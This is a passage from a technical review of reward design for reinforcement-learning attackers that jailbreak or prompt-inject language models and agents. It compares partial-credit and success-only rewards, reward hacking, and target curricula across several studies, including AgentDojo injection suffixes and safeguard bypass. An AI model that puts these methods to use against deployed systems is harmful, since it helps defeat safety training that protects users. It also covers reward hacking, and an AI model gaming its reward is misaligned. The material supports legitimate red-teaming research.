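Partial credit can help even without a fine scale. Suppose only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but one in ten gets the target to engage with part of the request, and each of those earns the same partial credit. Partial credit then raises the chance that a group of twelve attempts has differing rewards, and is therefore informative, from 1.2% to about 72%. But if the judge gives almost every failure the same low score, the groups remain uninformative.

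A designer can also make groups more informative by widening the definition of success while keeping rewards at 0 and 1. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* for a model that recommends films in reply to Reddit requests. When they rewarded a suggestion only if it matched one user's reply, 55% of groups had identical rewards. When they accepted a match with any user's reply, this fell to 12%. The red-teaming equivalent would be to reward any of several harmful outcomes. That would suit a search for failures of any kind, but it would undermine a test of one specific policy.

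### Small differences and judge noise

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the absolute size of the differences. Suppose half the attempts in a group earn 0.10 and half earn 0.12. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had succeeded and half had failed completely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which attempt scored higher.

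A success-only reward cannot produce such a small deviation, because in a group of twelve with at least one success and one failure, the deviation is always between 0.28 and 0.50. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for groups of eight, where the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51 if rewards are 0 or 1. If the reward is instead the share of n people who agree with a suggestion, dividing by the deviation can magnify one person's vote n times. In one of their runs with this averaged reward, training diverged after about 850 steps. Another averaged-reward run, on a different model and with controls on output length, did as well as one with 0/1 rewards, so Li and colleagues describe the magnification as a worst case.

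Magnification would do little harm if judges were exact. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as the true quality of a response plus an error. The spread of scores in a group then comes partly from quality and partly from error:

variance of scores ≈ variance of true quality + variance of errors

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group's advantages the same spread, however much of it is error. If a target refuses twelve times in slightly different words, the true differences between the attempts may be close to zero, but the advantages will be as large as in a group with real successes.

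The same paper tested the effect by training a language model with and without the division. With continuous scores from a reward model, omitting the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. Omitting it made little difference on math problems with exact 0/1 rewards. Neither experiment involved an attacker, but the contrast is consistent with magnified noise causing the harm. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agents, derives a lower limit on the expected squared error of an update. For a given amount of noise, halving the variance of a group's rewards doubles that limit.

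Scoring errors can even reverse an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a model judge may score the same response differently when only its presentation changes, and that such errors can flip the sign of an advantage if they are about as large as the true difference between responses. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one failed attempt is truly 0.1 better than another, the judge will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If the true difference is only 0.02, this rises to about 44%.

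Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many groups, although they waste attempts and make training less steady. With a systematic error, such as a judge consistently scoring long refusals higher than short ones, every group of failures will push the attacker towards provoking long refusals. Audits are needed to measure how often judges make such mistakes.

The bank's researchers limit the magnification by adding a floor of 0.1 to the deviation:

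Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (deviation + 0.1)

In the group with scores of 0.10 and 0.12, the advantages shrink from ±1 to about ±0.09. They shrink much less when the rewards are 0 and 1. An evenly divided group then gets advantages of ±0.83 instead of ±1, and a lone success among twelve attempts gets +2.44 instead of +3.32. The system also limits advantages to between −4 and 4 and skips any group whose deviation is below 0.001.

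The floor shrinks a real improvement of 0.02 just as much as an error of 0.02. It shrinks large errors less. If the judge wrongly gives half of a group 0.30 instead of 0.10, the advantages are still ±0.5. The floor also mainly reduces a noisy group's influence relative to other groups. The bank's system trains with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the updates, so if every group contains only noise, AdamW may partly undo the reduction.

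Liu and colleagues instead favour subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of attempts, across many prompts. A small difference in one group then stays small as long as other groups vary more widely. This may offer little protection against a very robust target early in training, when every group in the batch may consist of nearly identical failures.

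### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds terms to a reward to guide learning, can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

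Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential. For the cyclist, a state might be a position; for an attacker, it might be the conversation so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then adds the following term to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 1 and the potential rises towards the goal, riding towards the goal earns a bonus, riding away loses the same amount, and riding in a full circle earns nothing. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added terms if and only if it is optimal without them. This holds for any potential, though a misleading one may slow learning. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added term preserves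 the optimal policies in every environment.

The theorem has conditions. The potential must depend only on the state. If γ is 1, every episode must eventually reach a final state from which no further reward is available, and the potential of that state must be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the condition on the final potential also matters with discounting if an episode can end in several ways. For an episode of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

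shaped total = original total + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, but the final potential depends on how the episode ends, so it can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the ending with zero reward gives the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

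A single-turn attack consists of one step, from the goal to the end of the episode. If the final potential is zero, the added term is −Φ(starting state) for every attempt at that goal. Subtracting the group's mean removes this term, so a group of failures still has advantages of zero. Giving one failed attempt 0.4 and a worse one nothing requires different final potentials for different endings, which violates the condition. In a single-turn attack, therefore, any partial credit that changes what the attacker learns also changes the objective. The best attack may stay the same, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

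Treating each token as a separate step makes no difference here, because the potentials of half-written attacks cancel in the total reward, and standard GRPO applies that total to every token.

Longer episodes leave more room for shaping. In the following invented example, an attacker sends two messages and rewards are not discounted. The potential is 0.4 after the first exchange if the target has engaged with the topic, and 0 in every other state.

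| What happens | Added after first turn | Added after second turn | Reward for success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target refuses both messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target engages, then refuses | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The target engages, then complies | +0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Each conversation's total reward is the same as under a success-only reward, so the shaping doesn't help an algorithm that uses only those totals. It can help an algorithm that estimates the value of each turn, because the first message earns 0.4 before the attacker has learned what usually follows. If engaged conversations never lead to success, the estimate for the second turn falls to −0.4 and cancels that early reward. If some do succeed, the early reward will have encouraged the attacker to keep trying them.

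The turn rewards that Belaire and colleagues use do not have this structure, since the attacker keeps whatever it earns for each harmful reply. TRAP's bonuses for improvement do not have it either, but TRAP measures improvement against the best earlier score, so an attacker cannot earn the same gain repeatedly, as the cyclist did, by getting worse and then better.

### When a near miss pays more than a success

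Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1, and an attacker can choose between two attacks. One always fails but comes close enough to earn 0.4 each time. The other succeeds 25% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so its average reward is 0.25. An attacker that maximises average reward will choose the first attack, even though it never succeeds.

In general, let attack A succeed with probability q and earn an average of a when it fails, and let attack B succeed with probability p and earn an average of b when it fails. A has the higher expected reward when

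q + (1 − q)a > p + (1 − p)b

If A never succeeds, the condition is a > p + (1 − p)b. If B's failures also earn nothing, this reduces to a > p, so the reward for a near miss must exceed B's success rate. In the example, B would match A's average reward if B's failures earned 0.2 on average.

A reward can score every success above every failure and still favor a failing attack. In this example, the failing attack has the higher expected reward because it earns partial credit reliably. Under the bank's reward, a failure can earn almost 0.75, so an attack that never breaks the target but always earns 0.7 would have a higher expected reward than one that breaks it completely 60% of the time and otherwise meets a flat refusal. This follows from the formula; the researchers did not observe it.

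A cap on partial credit limits the problem. If no failure can earn more than b, an attack that never succeeds cannot have a higher expected reward than one whose success rate exceeds b. The cap also guarantees a minimum success rate for an attacker that has fully maximised its reward. Let p* be the highest success rate available. The maximising attacker's expected reward is at least p*. If its own success rate is q, its expected reward is at most q + (1 − q)b, so

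q ≥ (p* − b) / (1 − b)

With a cap of 0.4 and an available success rate of 80%, the attacker must succeed at least 67% of the time. If the available success rate is only 25%, the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A cap is therefore least useful against robust targets, where success rates are low and partial credit is most tempting. The guarantee also applies only to an attacker that has found the maximum reward, and training may stop well short of that.

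Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can cancel the effect of lowering the cap on partial credit. Suppose a near miss earns only 0.01, a rival attack earns 1 when it succeeds (10% of the time) and 0 otherwise, and a group contains six attempts of each kind. In 53% of such groups, no rival attempt succeeds, so every near miss gets an advantage of +1 and every rival attempt gets −1. When a rival attempt does succeed, the rewards spread much more widely, so the division reduces the rival's lead. Averaged over all such groups, the rival's advantage is about 0.76 lower than the near miss's, although its expected reward is ten times as high.

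Adding the bank's floor of 0.1 to the deviation reverses this result, putting the rival ahead by about 0.18. A low cap therefore needs a floor, or some other limit on magnification, to work as intended. But the floor also weakens the signal that partial credit was meant to provide in groups where every attempt fails. If the four failures that scored 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 earned a tenth of those amounts, the best of them would have an advantage of about 0.22 with the floor and 1.71 without it.

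These calculations assume that the attacker cannot tell in advance which of the rival attempts will work. If the successful ones have something in common, the attacker can learn to produce it, and the success rate will rise. Small changes to a near miss may also be enough to make it succeed. The near-miss condition identifies the strategy with the highest reward, but training may end up at a different one.

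### Hackable rewards

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when it is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected reward under a substitute, or proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

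J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy that is worse under the true reward then gets the higher proxy reward. The two attacks in the near-miss example meet this definition if the true reward is success and the proxy is a partial-success reward. The attack that always fails has the lower success rate (0 against 0.25) but the higher proxy reward (0.4 against 0.25).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is very hard to rule out. If every possible policy is available, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies close to the highest reward does not help. But for a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable pairs that rank some policies differently, provided that at least two policies in the set behave differently.

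Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Even a credit of 0.01 makes a reward hackable under it, because an attacker that always earns the credit would have a higher expected reward than one that uses a perfect attack once in 200 attempts and writes nonsense the rest of the time. Few designers would worry about that, since using the perfect attack more often would earn far more. The results also assume a finite environment and cover every pair of policies, including those that training is unlikely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may not lead to hacking, and they recommend validating a trained policy before using it.

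A success-only reward avoids the near-miss problem because failures earn nothing. But unless the judge is perfect, this reward is also a proxy, and an attacker can raise it with attempts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Which reward produces the better attacker depends on quantities that none of these results provide, including how often near misses develop into successes and how large the judge's errors are compared with the real differences between failures. Designers can only learn these quantities by training attackers and checking what they produce.

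## Experiments comparing partial-success and success-only rewards

The simplest way to measure the effect of partial credit is to train the same attacker twice and change only the reward. Three studies come close to doing this. Partial credit helped against most of their targets but hurt against two, in one case by 17 percentage points. In the experiment where it hurt, though, the two rewards differed in more than how they scored failures, and successes were common enough for the attacker to start learning with little help from partial credit.

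### One attacker, four small targets

Researchers at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute ran the most direct comparison of the two rewards in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. Their attacker is a small neural network that chooses among five ways of rewriting an attack template, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The system inserts harmful questions into the template, sends them to the target, and compares each reply with a reference answer from a version of Vicuna, an older chatbot, that has no safety training. An encoder turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how close the texts are in meaning. The network learns by PPO from 20 questions.

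One version of the attacker received the similarity score itself as its reward, so a failed attempt could get partial credit. The other received 1 if the similarity was above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained each version five times against each of four open-weight targets with one to four billion parameters. For the final results, they counted a reply as a success if its similarity was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal phrase. The table gives the ASR in each case, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "No attack" means the researchers sent the harmful questions unmodified.

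| Target | No attack | Success-only reward | Partial-success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

Partial credit did better than the success-only reward on the two Llama models and worse on the other two, and the losses were larger than the gains. The intervals for the two rewards overlap on both Llama models, though only barely on the 3B model. Treating the errors as independent gives a rough 95% range for the gain from partial credit of −2 to 10 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 1 to 7 points on Llama-3.2-3B. The corresponding range for the loss is 11 to 23 points on Qwen3-4B and 5 to 15 points on Tiny-aya. Five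 training runs are too few for these ranges to be exact, but the losses are much harder to explain by chance than the gains.

Partial credit also made the results more consistent. On every target, the interval for the success-only reward is roughly two to four times as wide as the interval for partial credit. Someone who can do only one training run might accept a slightly lower average to reduce the risk of a bad run, but on Qwen3-4B even the lower end of the success-only interval is well above any result with partial credit.

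The abstract of *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* names partial credit and longer episodes as the main drivers of success. The results for unguarded targets support this only for the Llama models, where both helped. On Qwen3-4B, the shortest episodes (five steps) worked best, and on Tiny-aya, episode length made little difference.

### Explaining the split

The Alberta researchers suggest that success-only rewards do worse against targets that refuse more often, because successes are then too rare for PPO to learn from. They argue that partial credit can hinder learning on easier targets if similarity to the reference answer doesn't predict success well.

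Qwen3-4B does not fit this account well. Unmodified requests succeeded less often against it (16.3%) than against Llama-3.2-3B (25.0%), yet the success-only reward did much better than the partial-success reward on Qwen3-4B and worse on Llama-3.2-3B. This evidence is not decisive, because the intervals for the two success rates overlap heavily, leaving it unclear which model has the higher rate. The attacker also starts from hand-written templates, which may succeed against a model that refuses plain requests. The success rate at the start of training, with the templates in place, would be a better test of the explanation.

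A more basic problem is that successes don't seem to have been rare on any of the four targets. The lowest success rate for unmodified requests was 13.8%. If each of the 20 questions in a batch independently had that chance of success, about 95% of batches would contain at least one success. A success-only attacker would therefore nearly always have had something to learn from, so the cold-start problem hardly arises under these conditions.

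The results also count against the second half of the explanation, that partial credit taught the attacker to pursue similarity at the expense of success. If it had, the attacker's replies should have had a lower success rate but higher similarity, the quantity partial credit was supposed to reward. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker trained with partial credit did have a lower success rate than the success-only attacker, but its average similarity was also lower, at 0.57 against 0.65. On Tiny-aya, its average similarity was lower too, at 0.66 against 0.68.

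The exact reward formulas may be another explanation. The main text of *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* describes the graded reward as the average similarity over the questions, but the appendix defines it as the highest similarity among them, divided by the number of steps in an episode. If the experiments used the second version, a template that worked on one question could receive as much reward as a template that worked on all 20, so the attacker would have had little incentive to improve its average.

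The appendix also defines the success-only reward as the share of questions on which the attack succeeded, with a check for refusal phrases. This is almost exactly the ASR that the researchers report at the end, so the success-only attacker was trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it, while the other attacker was trained on one only loosely related to it. A share also gives the attacker more information than a single 0 or 1. Three successes among 20 questions would earn 0.15 and five would earn 0.25, so the attacker could tell a slightly better template from a slightly worse one even though no individual failure earned anything.

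A fairer test would reward one attacker for average similarity and the other for its share of successes, and apply the same refusal check to both. If the partial-success reward still did worse on Qwen3-4B, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

### Similarity as a measure of success

An error in the similarity score affects both training and evaluation. The Alberta researchers acknowledge that some of Vicuna's reference answers may be refusals, which could inflate the success rate. The check for refusal phrases should catch many of these cases in the reported ASR. The graded reward has no such check, so an attacker could earn nearly full credit when the target's refusal resembles a refusal in the reference set. Under the highest-similarity version, a single such reference could give a high reward to a batch in which every question failed.

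In one of the paper's example runs, an attempt partway through reached a similarity of 0.78, well above the threshold, and still failed. The attempt that counted as a success reached 0.93. The harmful question was how to teach children to get hold of and use firearms. The published excerpt of the reply is largely ordinary safety advice, such as storing guns securely and finding a qualified instructor, so a human judge might not have called it a jailbreak.

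### Bonuses and shifted rewards

The Alberta researchers also tried adding a bonus of 10 or 20 to the graded reward, given once per episode when the average similarity passed a set threshold. The bonus produced no measurable gain on any target, and on Qwen3-4B the attacker did slightly better without it. They conclude that the graded reward was already sufficient.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3-4B result, where the success-only reward beat the graded reward by 17 points. A bonus of 10 is far larger than any similarity score, so an attacker that often received it would in effect have been training on a success reward. But if the bonus had the same 0.7 threshold as success, an attacker whose average similarity was around 0.6 may have received it too rarely to learn from it.

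In another test, they subtracted 1 from the similarity, so the reward ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. This made the attacker worse, most of all on Qwen3-4B. When every episode has the same number of steps, subtracting a constant from each step's reward lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The drop in performance must therefore come from how the system learns.

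One possible cause is the rule for choosing the template at the start of an episode. It scores each template higher the more reward the template has accumulated and lower the more often the system has tried it. If rewards are negative, an untried template always scores higher than a tried one, so the system keeps moving on from templates that worked. The main comparison used the same rule, so changing the reward there may have changed which templates the attacker started from as well as what it learned to do with them.

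### Adding a safeguard

The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from a second set of runs, in which a safeguard model checked both the prompt and the reply. The safeguards were two versions of Llama Guard and two of ShieldGemma, all classifiers that detect harmful text. Partial credit beat the success-only reward in every pairing of target and safeguard.

With the safeguard added, partial-success rewards did better than success-only rewards even on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya, where they had done worse without it. The researchers had predicted a change in this direction. The safeguard makes success rarer without changing the model behind it, so comparing each model with and without it avoids having to rank different models by how often they refuse.

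However, they also limited these runs to 10,000 interactions because running three models at each step took a lot of compute. A reward that helps an attacker learn quickly has an advantage in a short run, even if a success-only attacker would eventually catch up. The reversal could therefore be due to the harder task, the shorter training, or both.

When a safeguard is present, the system replaces every blocked prompt or reply with a fixed refusal text. For a given question, all blocked attempts then have the same similarity to the reference answer, so the graded reward does not reflect how close each one came to getting through. It can still distinguish blocked attempts from those that produced a reply, and it can rank the replies. Part of its advantage may come from rewarding attempts for getting past the safeguard, which the staged scores in the previous sections are designed to do.

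### When the environment checks success

In Nellessen and Kachman's experiment, partial credit did not affect whether an attack counted as a success, because the environment checked what the agent did. To test the effect of the judge model's score for the coherence of the attacker's strategy, they set that score to zero for a whole training run. Failed attacks then earned nothing, so the reward was success-only, though penalties still reduced it for some successes.

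They tested both attackers on 41 difficult tasks that neither had trained on, with 100 attempts at each.

| Measure | With coherence score | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| ASR@10 | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| Attempts in which the agent refused | 10.0% | 14.9% |

The difference in ASR@10 is about twice the difference in ASR, and amounts to about seven of the 41 tasks. The coherence score seems to have helped mostly by enabling the attacker to succeed at more tasks, rather than by making it more reliable on tasks it could already do.

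The comparison has a flaw that could account for part of the gain. The attacker with the coherence score trained on conversations of up to three messages, while the attacker without it trained on single messages. Nellessen and Kachman argue that this difference shouldn't matter, because a separate experiment found similar peak success rates for the two formats during training, 77.4% for conversations and 73.1% for single messages. But that 4.3-point gap is about half of the 8.5-point gain they attribute to the coherence score.

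The difference could also be due to chance. Nellessen and Kachman estimate from the variation between tasks that the 67.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 55.1% to 77.2%, a range that includes 58.5%. Comparing the two attackers task by task would be more sensitive, since both faced the same tasks, but it would not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Nellessen and Kachman added the coherence score because successes are rare at first, but its benefit unexpectedly appeared later in training. Both attackers improved quickly at the start, and the one without the score levelled off earlier and lower. The fast start is partly explained by the training tasks, which were limited to those on which the untrained attacker succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time. At those rates, between 63% and 97% of groups of 16 attempts would be informative even under a success-only reward.

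The later gain may have occurred because the coherence score still provides a training signal after the attacker has become good at a task. If all 16 attempts succeed and no penalty applies, a success-only reward gives them identical scores, while a coherence score can still rank them. The judge also marks down attacks that provoke a refusal by being too obvious, which may explain why the agent refused less often. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the different message formats.

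Nellessen and Kachman also state that removing the coherence score reduced transfer to other targets. They published transfer results only for the attacker trained with the score, so those results don't show how partial credit affected transfer. That attacker succeeded in 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in no more than 1% against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku.

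### Separating the reward from the training

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that partial credit can improve learning. They tested AutoInject, which gives partial credit by comparing each new suffix with the best one so far. They ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's tools and uses a program to check whether an attack achieved its goal. They removed the comparison score, the reinforcement learning, or both. Without reinforcement learning, the attacker still wrote suffixes but its weights never changed.

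| Version | ASR on GPT-4.1-nano | ASR on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with comparison score | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Comparison score only | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

On GPT-5-nano, the comparison score added 2 points when the attacker's weights were fixed and nearly 12 points when the attacker was being trained. If the score only helped the system pick out good suffixes, it should have helped a fixed attacker about as much. The larger gain with training suggests that the attacker learned something from comparing failures that it could not learn from the other rewards alone.

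The banking tasks provide 144 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the system trains a new attacker for each. The gain of nearly 12 points equals about 17 more successful combinations. Treating the two versions as independent samples gives a rough 95% range of 1 to 22 points. This result comes from many short training runs, so it depends less on one lucky or unlucky run than Nellessen and Kachman's result does.

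Chen and colleagues conclude that the comparison score matters most when successes are rare, since it added less than 3 points on the easier target, GPT-4.1-nano. The results don't show this, because the attacker already succeeded 95.1% of the time on that target and had little room to improve. The comparison score cut the failure rate by about half on GPT-4.1-nano, from 4.9% to 2.3%, and by about 15% on GPT-5-nano, from 75.0% to 63.4%. The change on GPT-4.1-nano amounts to only about four combinations, so it could be chance.

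The version without the comparison score still gave a reward of 0.3 if the agent completed the user's task, so it was not a pure success-only system either. Suppose all eight suffixes in a group fail, but two of them disrupt the user's task. The other six receive 0.3 each and get an advantage of 0.58, while the two disruptive suffixes get −1.73. The attacker learns to avoid disrupting the user's task, which a completely ineffective suffix also does. This second form of partial credit may have hindered the attacker, and the comparison score may have helped partly by counteracting it. A version that rewarded only successful attacks would settle this.

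A further test kept the full reward but replaced the learning attacker with a random search, which altered 30% of the best suffix at each step and kept the change if the reward rose. The search reached 16.0% against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks, about the same as an untrained attacker without the comparison score. Its ASR on the full benchmark was lower than the trained attacker's for all five targets, with the largest gap on Gemini 2.5 Flash (34.0% against 58.0%). It also did worse against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7.6% against 12.6%), although the trained attacker's result for that model covers only the banking tasks. The more detailed reward helped little against the harder target unless the attacker could learn from it.

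### Comparisons that leave the question open

Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject, which uses partial credit, against RL-Hammer, which uses a success-only reward, on eight combinations of task and goal from across the benchmark. AutoInject did better on four of five targets. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 48.3% of the time, against 25.0% for RL-Hammer. However, the two systems differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

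However, the two systems had trained on different data. RL-Hammer trained one attacker on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries. AutoInject trained its suffixes on five banking combinations, chosen because attacks on them had succeeded most often, with up to 260 queries for each suffix. AutoInject reused one suffix for all eight tests, while RL-Hammer wrote a new attack for each. On GPT-5-nano, the target both had trained against, RL-Hammer had a success rate of 25.0% and AutoInject had 10.0%. All of RL-Hammer's successes were on the two banking combinations in the test. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though it may help a designer choose a system for a particular job.

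*TRAP* uses the most elaborate partial credit of these systems but does not compare it with a simpler reward. Its experiments varied the arrangement of the attack strategies and the use of earlier successful attacks as examples. Every bonus kept the same preset value throughout, so it is unknown whether the bonuses for near misses and improvement contributed to the success rates of 45.6% to 97.9% that TRAP reached on six of its seven targets.

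The seventh target, GPT-OSS-120B, shows that partial credit does not guarantee a first success. TRAP failed on all 520 goals, with up to ten attempts at each, and so did the four rival methods. Every variant of TRAP that the developers tried on a smaller set of goals also scored 0%. If a target refuses everything in much the same way, its failures may not differ in ways that partial credit can usefully reward.

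TRAP's results also varied between runs with the same reward. In three runs on the same 30 goals, its ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 43.3%, 43.3% and 53.3%. The ten-point spread is only three goals, but it is larger than several of the differences that other researchers attribute to changing the reward.

A March 2026 study compared four rewards for Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account tries to gain administrator rights. The additional terms rewarded speed and low cost, not partial success. The starting policy already succeeded 76% of the time, and success rates peaked between 87% and 90% under all four rewards. Successes were common enough for the attacker to learn from any of the rewards, so the similar results are not evidence that partial credit makes no difference when successes are rare.

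### Results side by side

The starting rates in the table are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently. For Chen and colleagues' targets, the rate is how often the best hand-written attack succeeded across the whole benchmark.

| Study and target | Success rate before training | Kind of partial credit | Is success measured independently of the partial credit? | ASR without and with partial credit |
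|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*: Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8%, unmodified requests | Similarity to a reference answer | No, both use the same similarity score | 32.4% and 36.8% |
| Same study: Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0%, unmodified requests | Same | No | 31.4% and 35.2% |
| Same study: Qwen3-4B | 16.3%, unmodified requests | Same | No | 63.1% and 46.4% |
| Same study: Tiny-aya | 38.8%, unmodified requests | Same | No | 59.2% and 49.4% |
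| Same study: all four targets with safeguards | Low, no single figure | Same | No | Higher with partial credit in every pairing |
| Nellessen and Kachman: Qwen2.5-32B agent | 1.7% on test tasks, 6–20% on training tasks | Coherence of the attacker's strategy | Yes, the environment checks the agent's actions | 58.5% and 67.0%, with different message formats in training |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-4.1-nano agent | 20.5% | Comparison with the best suffix so far | Yes, a program checks the agent's actions | 95.1% and 97.7%, with credit for the user's task in both |
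| Same study: GPT-5-nano agent | 1.6% | Same | Yes | 25.0% and 36.6%, with credit for the user's task in both |
| *TRAP*: GPT-OSS-120B | 0% for all four rival methods | Graded reply with bonuses | No, the same evaluator scores both | Not tested without; 0% with |

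## Experiments that change the target or the schedule during training

TRAP's graded reward never produced a successful attack against GPT-OSS-120B. Against such a target, a designer can keep the same scoring for failures and change what the attacker trains against, so that some attempts succeed outright. Some methods keep a success-only reward when they do this. Others also reward the attacker for beating an easier model, which gives it partial credit.

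### Learning from weaker agents

An early form of the idea appears in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), in which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues searched for starting conditions that would make a trained agent fail, meaning that a simulated car hit a wall or a simulated humanoid fell over. The finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test as long as its entire 300,000-episode training would have turned up about three falls. Each episode was recorded only as a failure or not, with no intermediate outcomes to guide the search.

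Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed far more often. To test the finished agent, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 33 episodes for the humanoid and 5 for the car. The median reduction compared with random testing was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car.

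The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the stronger agent's failures. In a toy example, Uesato and colleagues write the chance of failure as the product of two numbers, one for the starting conditions and one for the agent. If the weaker agent fails r times as often, its records can be used to identify dangerous conditions r times as fast. The search only needs to rank the conditions, so it can use these records even though they don't show how often the stronger agent will fail.

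Repeating old failures worked much less well. Restarting the humanoid from conditions that had made it fall during training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to produce a fall. Most of those conditions no longer made it fall, but the pattern the network had learned from them still held. Similarly, an attacker trained on a weak language model might learn attacks that later stop working, but also learn patterns that still help it find new ones.

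### A sequence of increasingly robust targets

Yin and colleagues tested this on current models with their target curriculum. Between stages, they change only the target and keep the training algorithm, goals and instructions the same. Each stage continues training the attacker from the previous stage and uses a success-only reward.

A short test determines the next target. The researchers freeze the attacker's weights and run the attacker against the candidate targets on the training cases. If it beats the final target at least once, they go straight to that target. Otherwise, they pick the most robust candidate that it beats at least once. If it can't beat any candidate, the procedure stops and reports failure. The test takes less compute than estimating the chance of an informative group, and is used in place of that estimate.

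The experiments used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection test cases in which an agent handles shopping, software projects on GitHub, or everyday tasks. Yin and colleagues trained on the GitHub cases and tested on all 560. Their two final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Final target | Targets used in training, in order | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Luna only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
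| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Terra only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

ASR@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. The two curricula that end with Luna give the most informative comparison. Each has one easier stage, and they differ only in the model used for that stage, yet ASR@10 is 87.5% with GPT-5-nano and 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini. An extra stage of training is therefore not enough. The comparison for Terra is harder to interpret because the better curriculum also has one more stage, and so more training. The published figures have no error ranges, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

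About a third of the test cases are the GitHub cases the attacker trained on. The results for each kind of task imply an ASR@10 of roughly 85% for Luna and 39% for Terra on the other cases, so most of what the attacker learned carried over to new tasks.

Success against an easy target was a poor predictor of success against a hard one. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model but almost never beat Luna, even after further training on Luna. In an example from Yin and colleagues, this attacker openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic they say robust models are trained to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano avoided doing so. One example can't establish the cause, but it fits Uesato and colleagues' assumption, since GPT-4o-mini seems to have failed for reasons that didn't apply to Luna.

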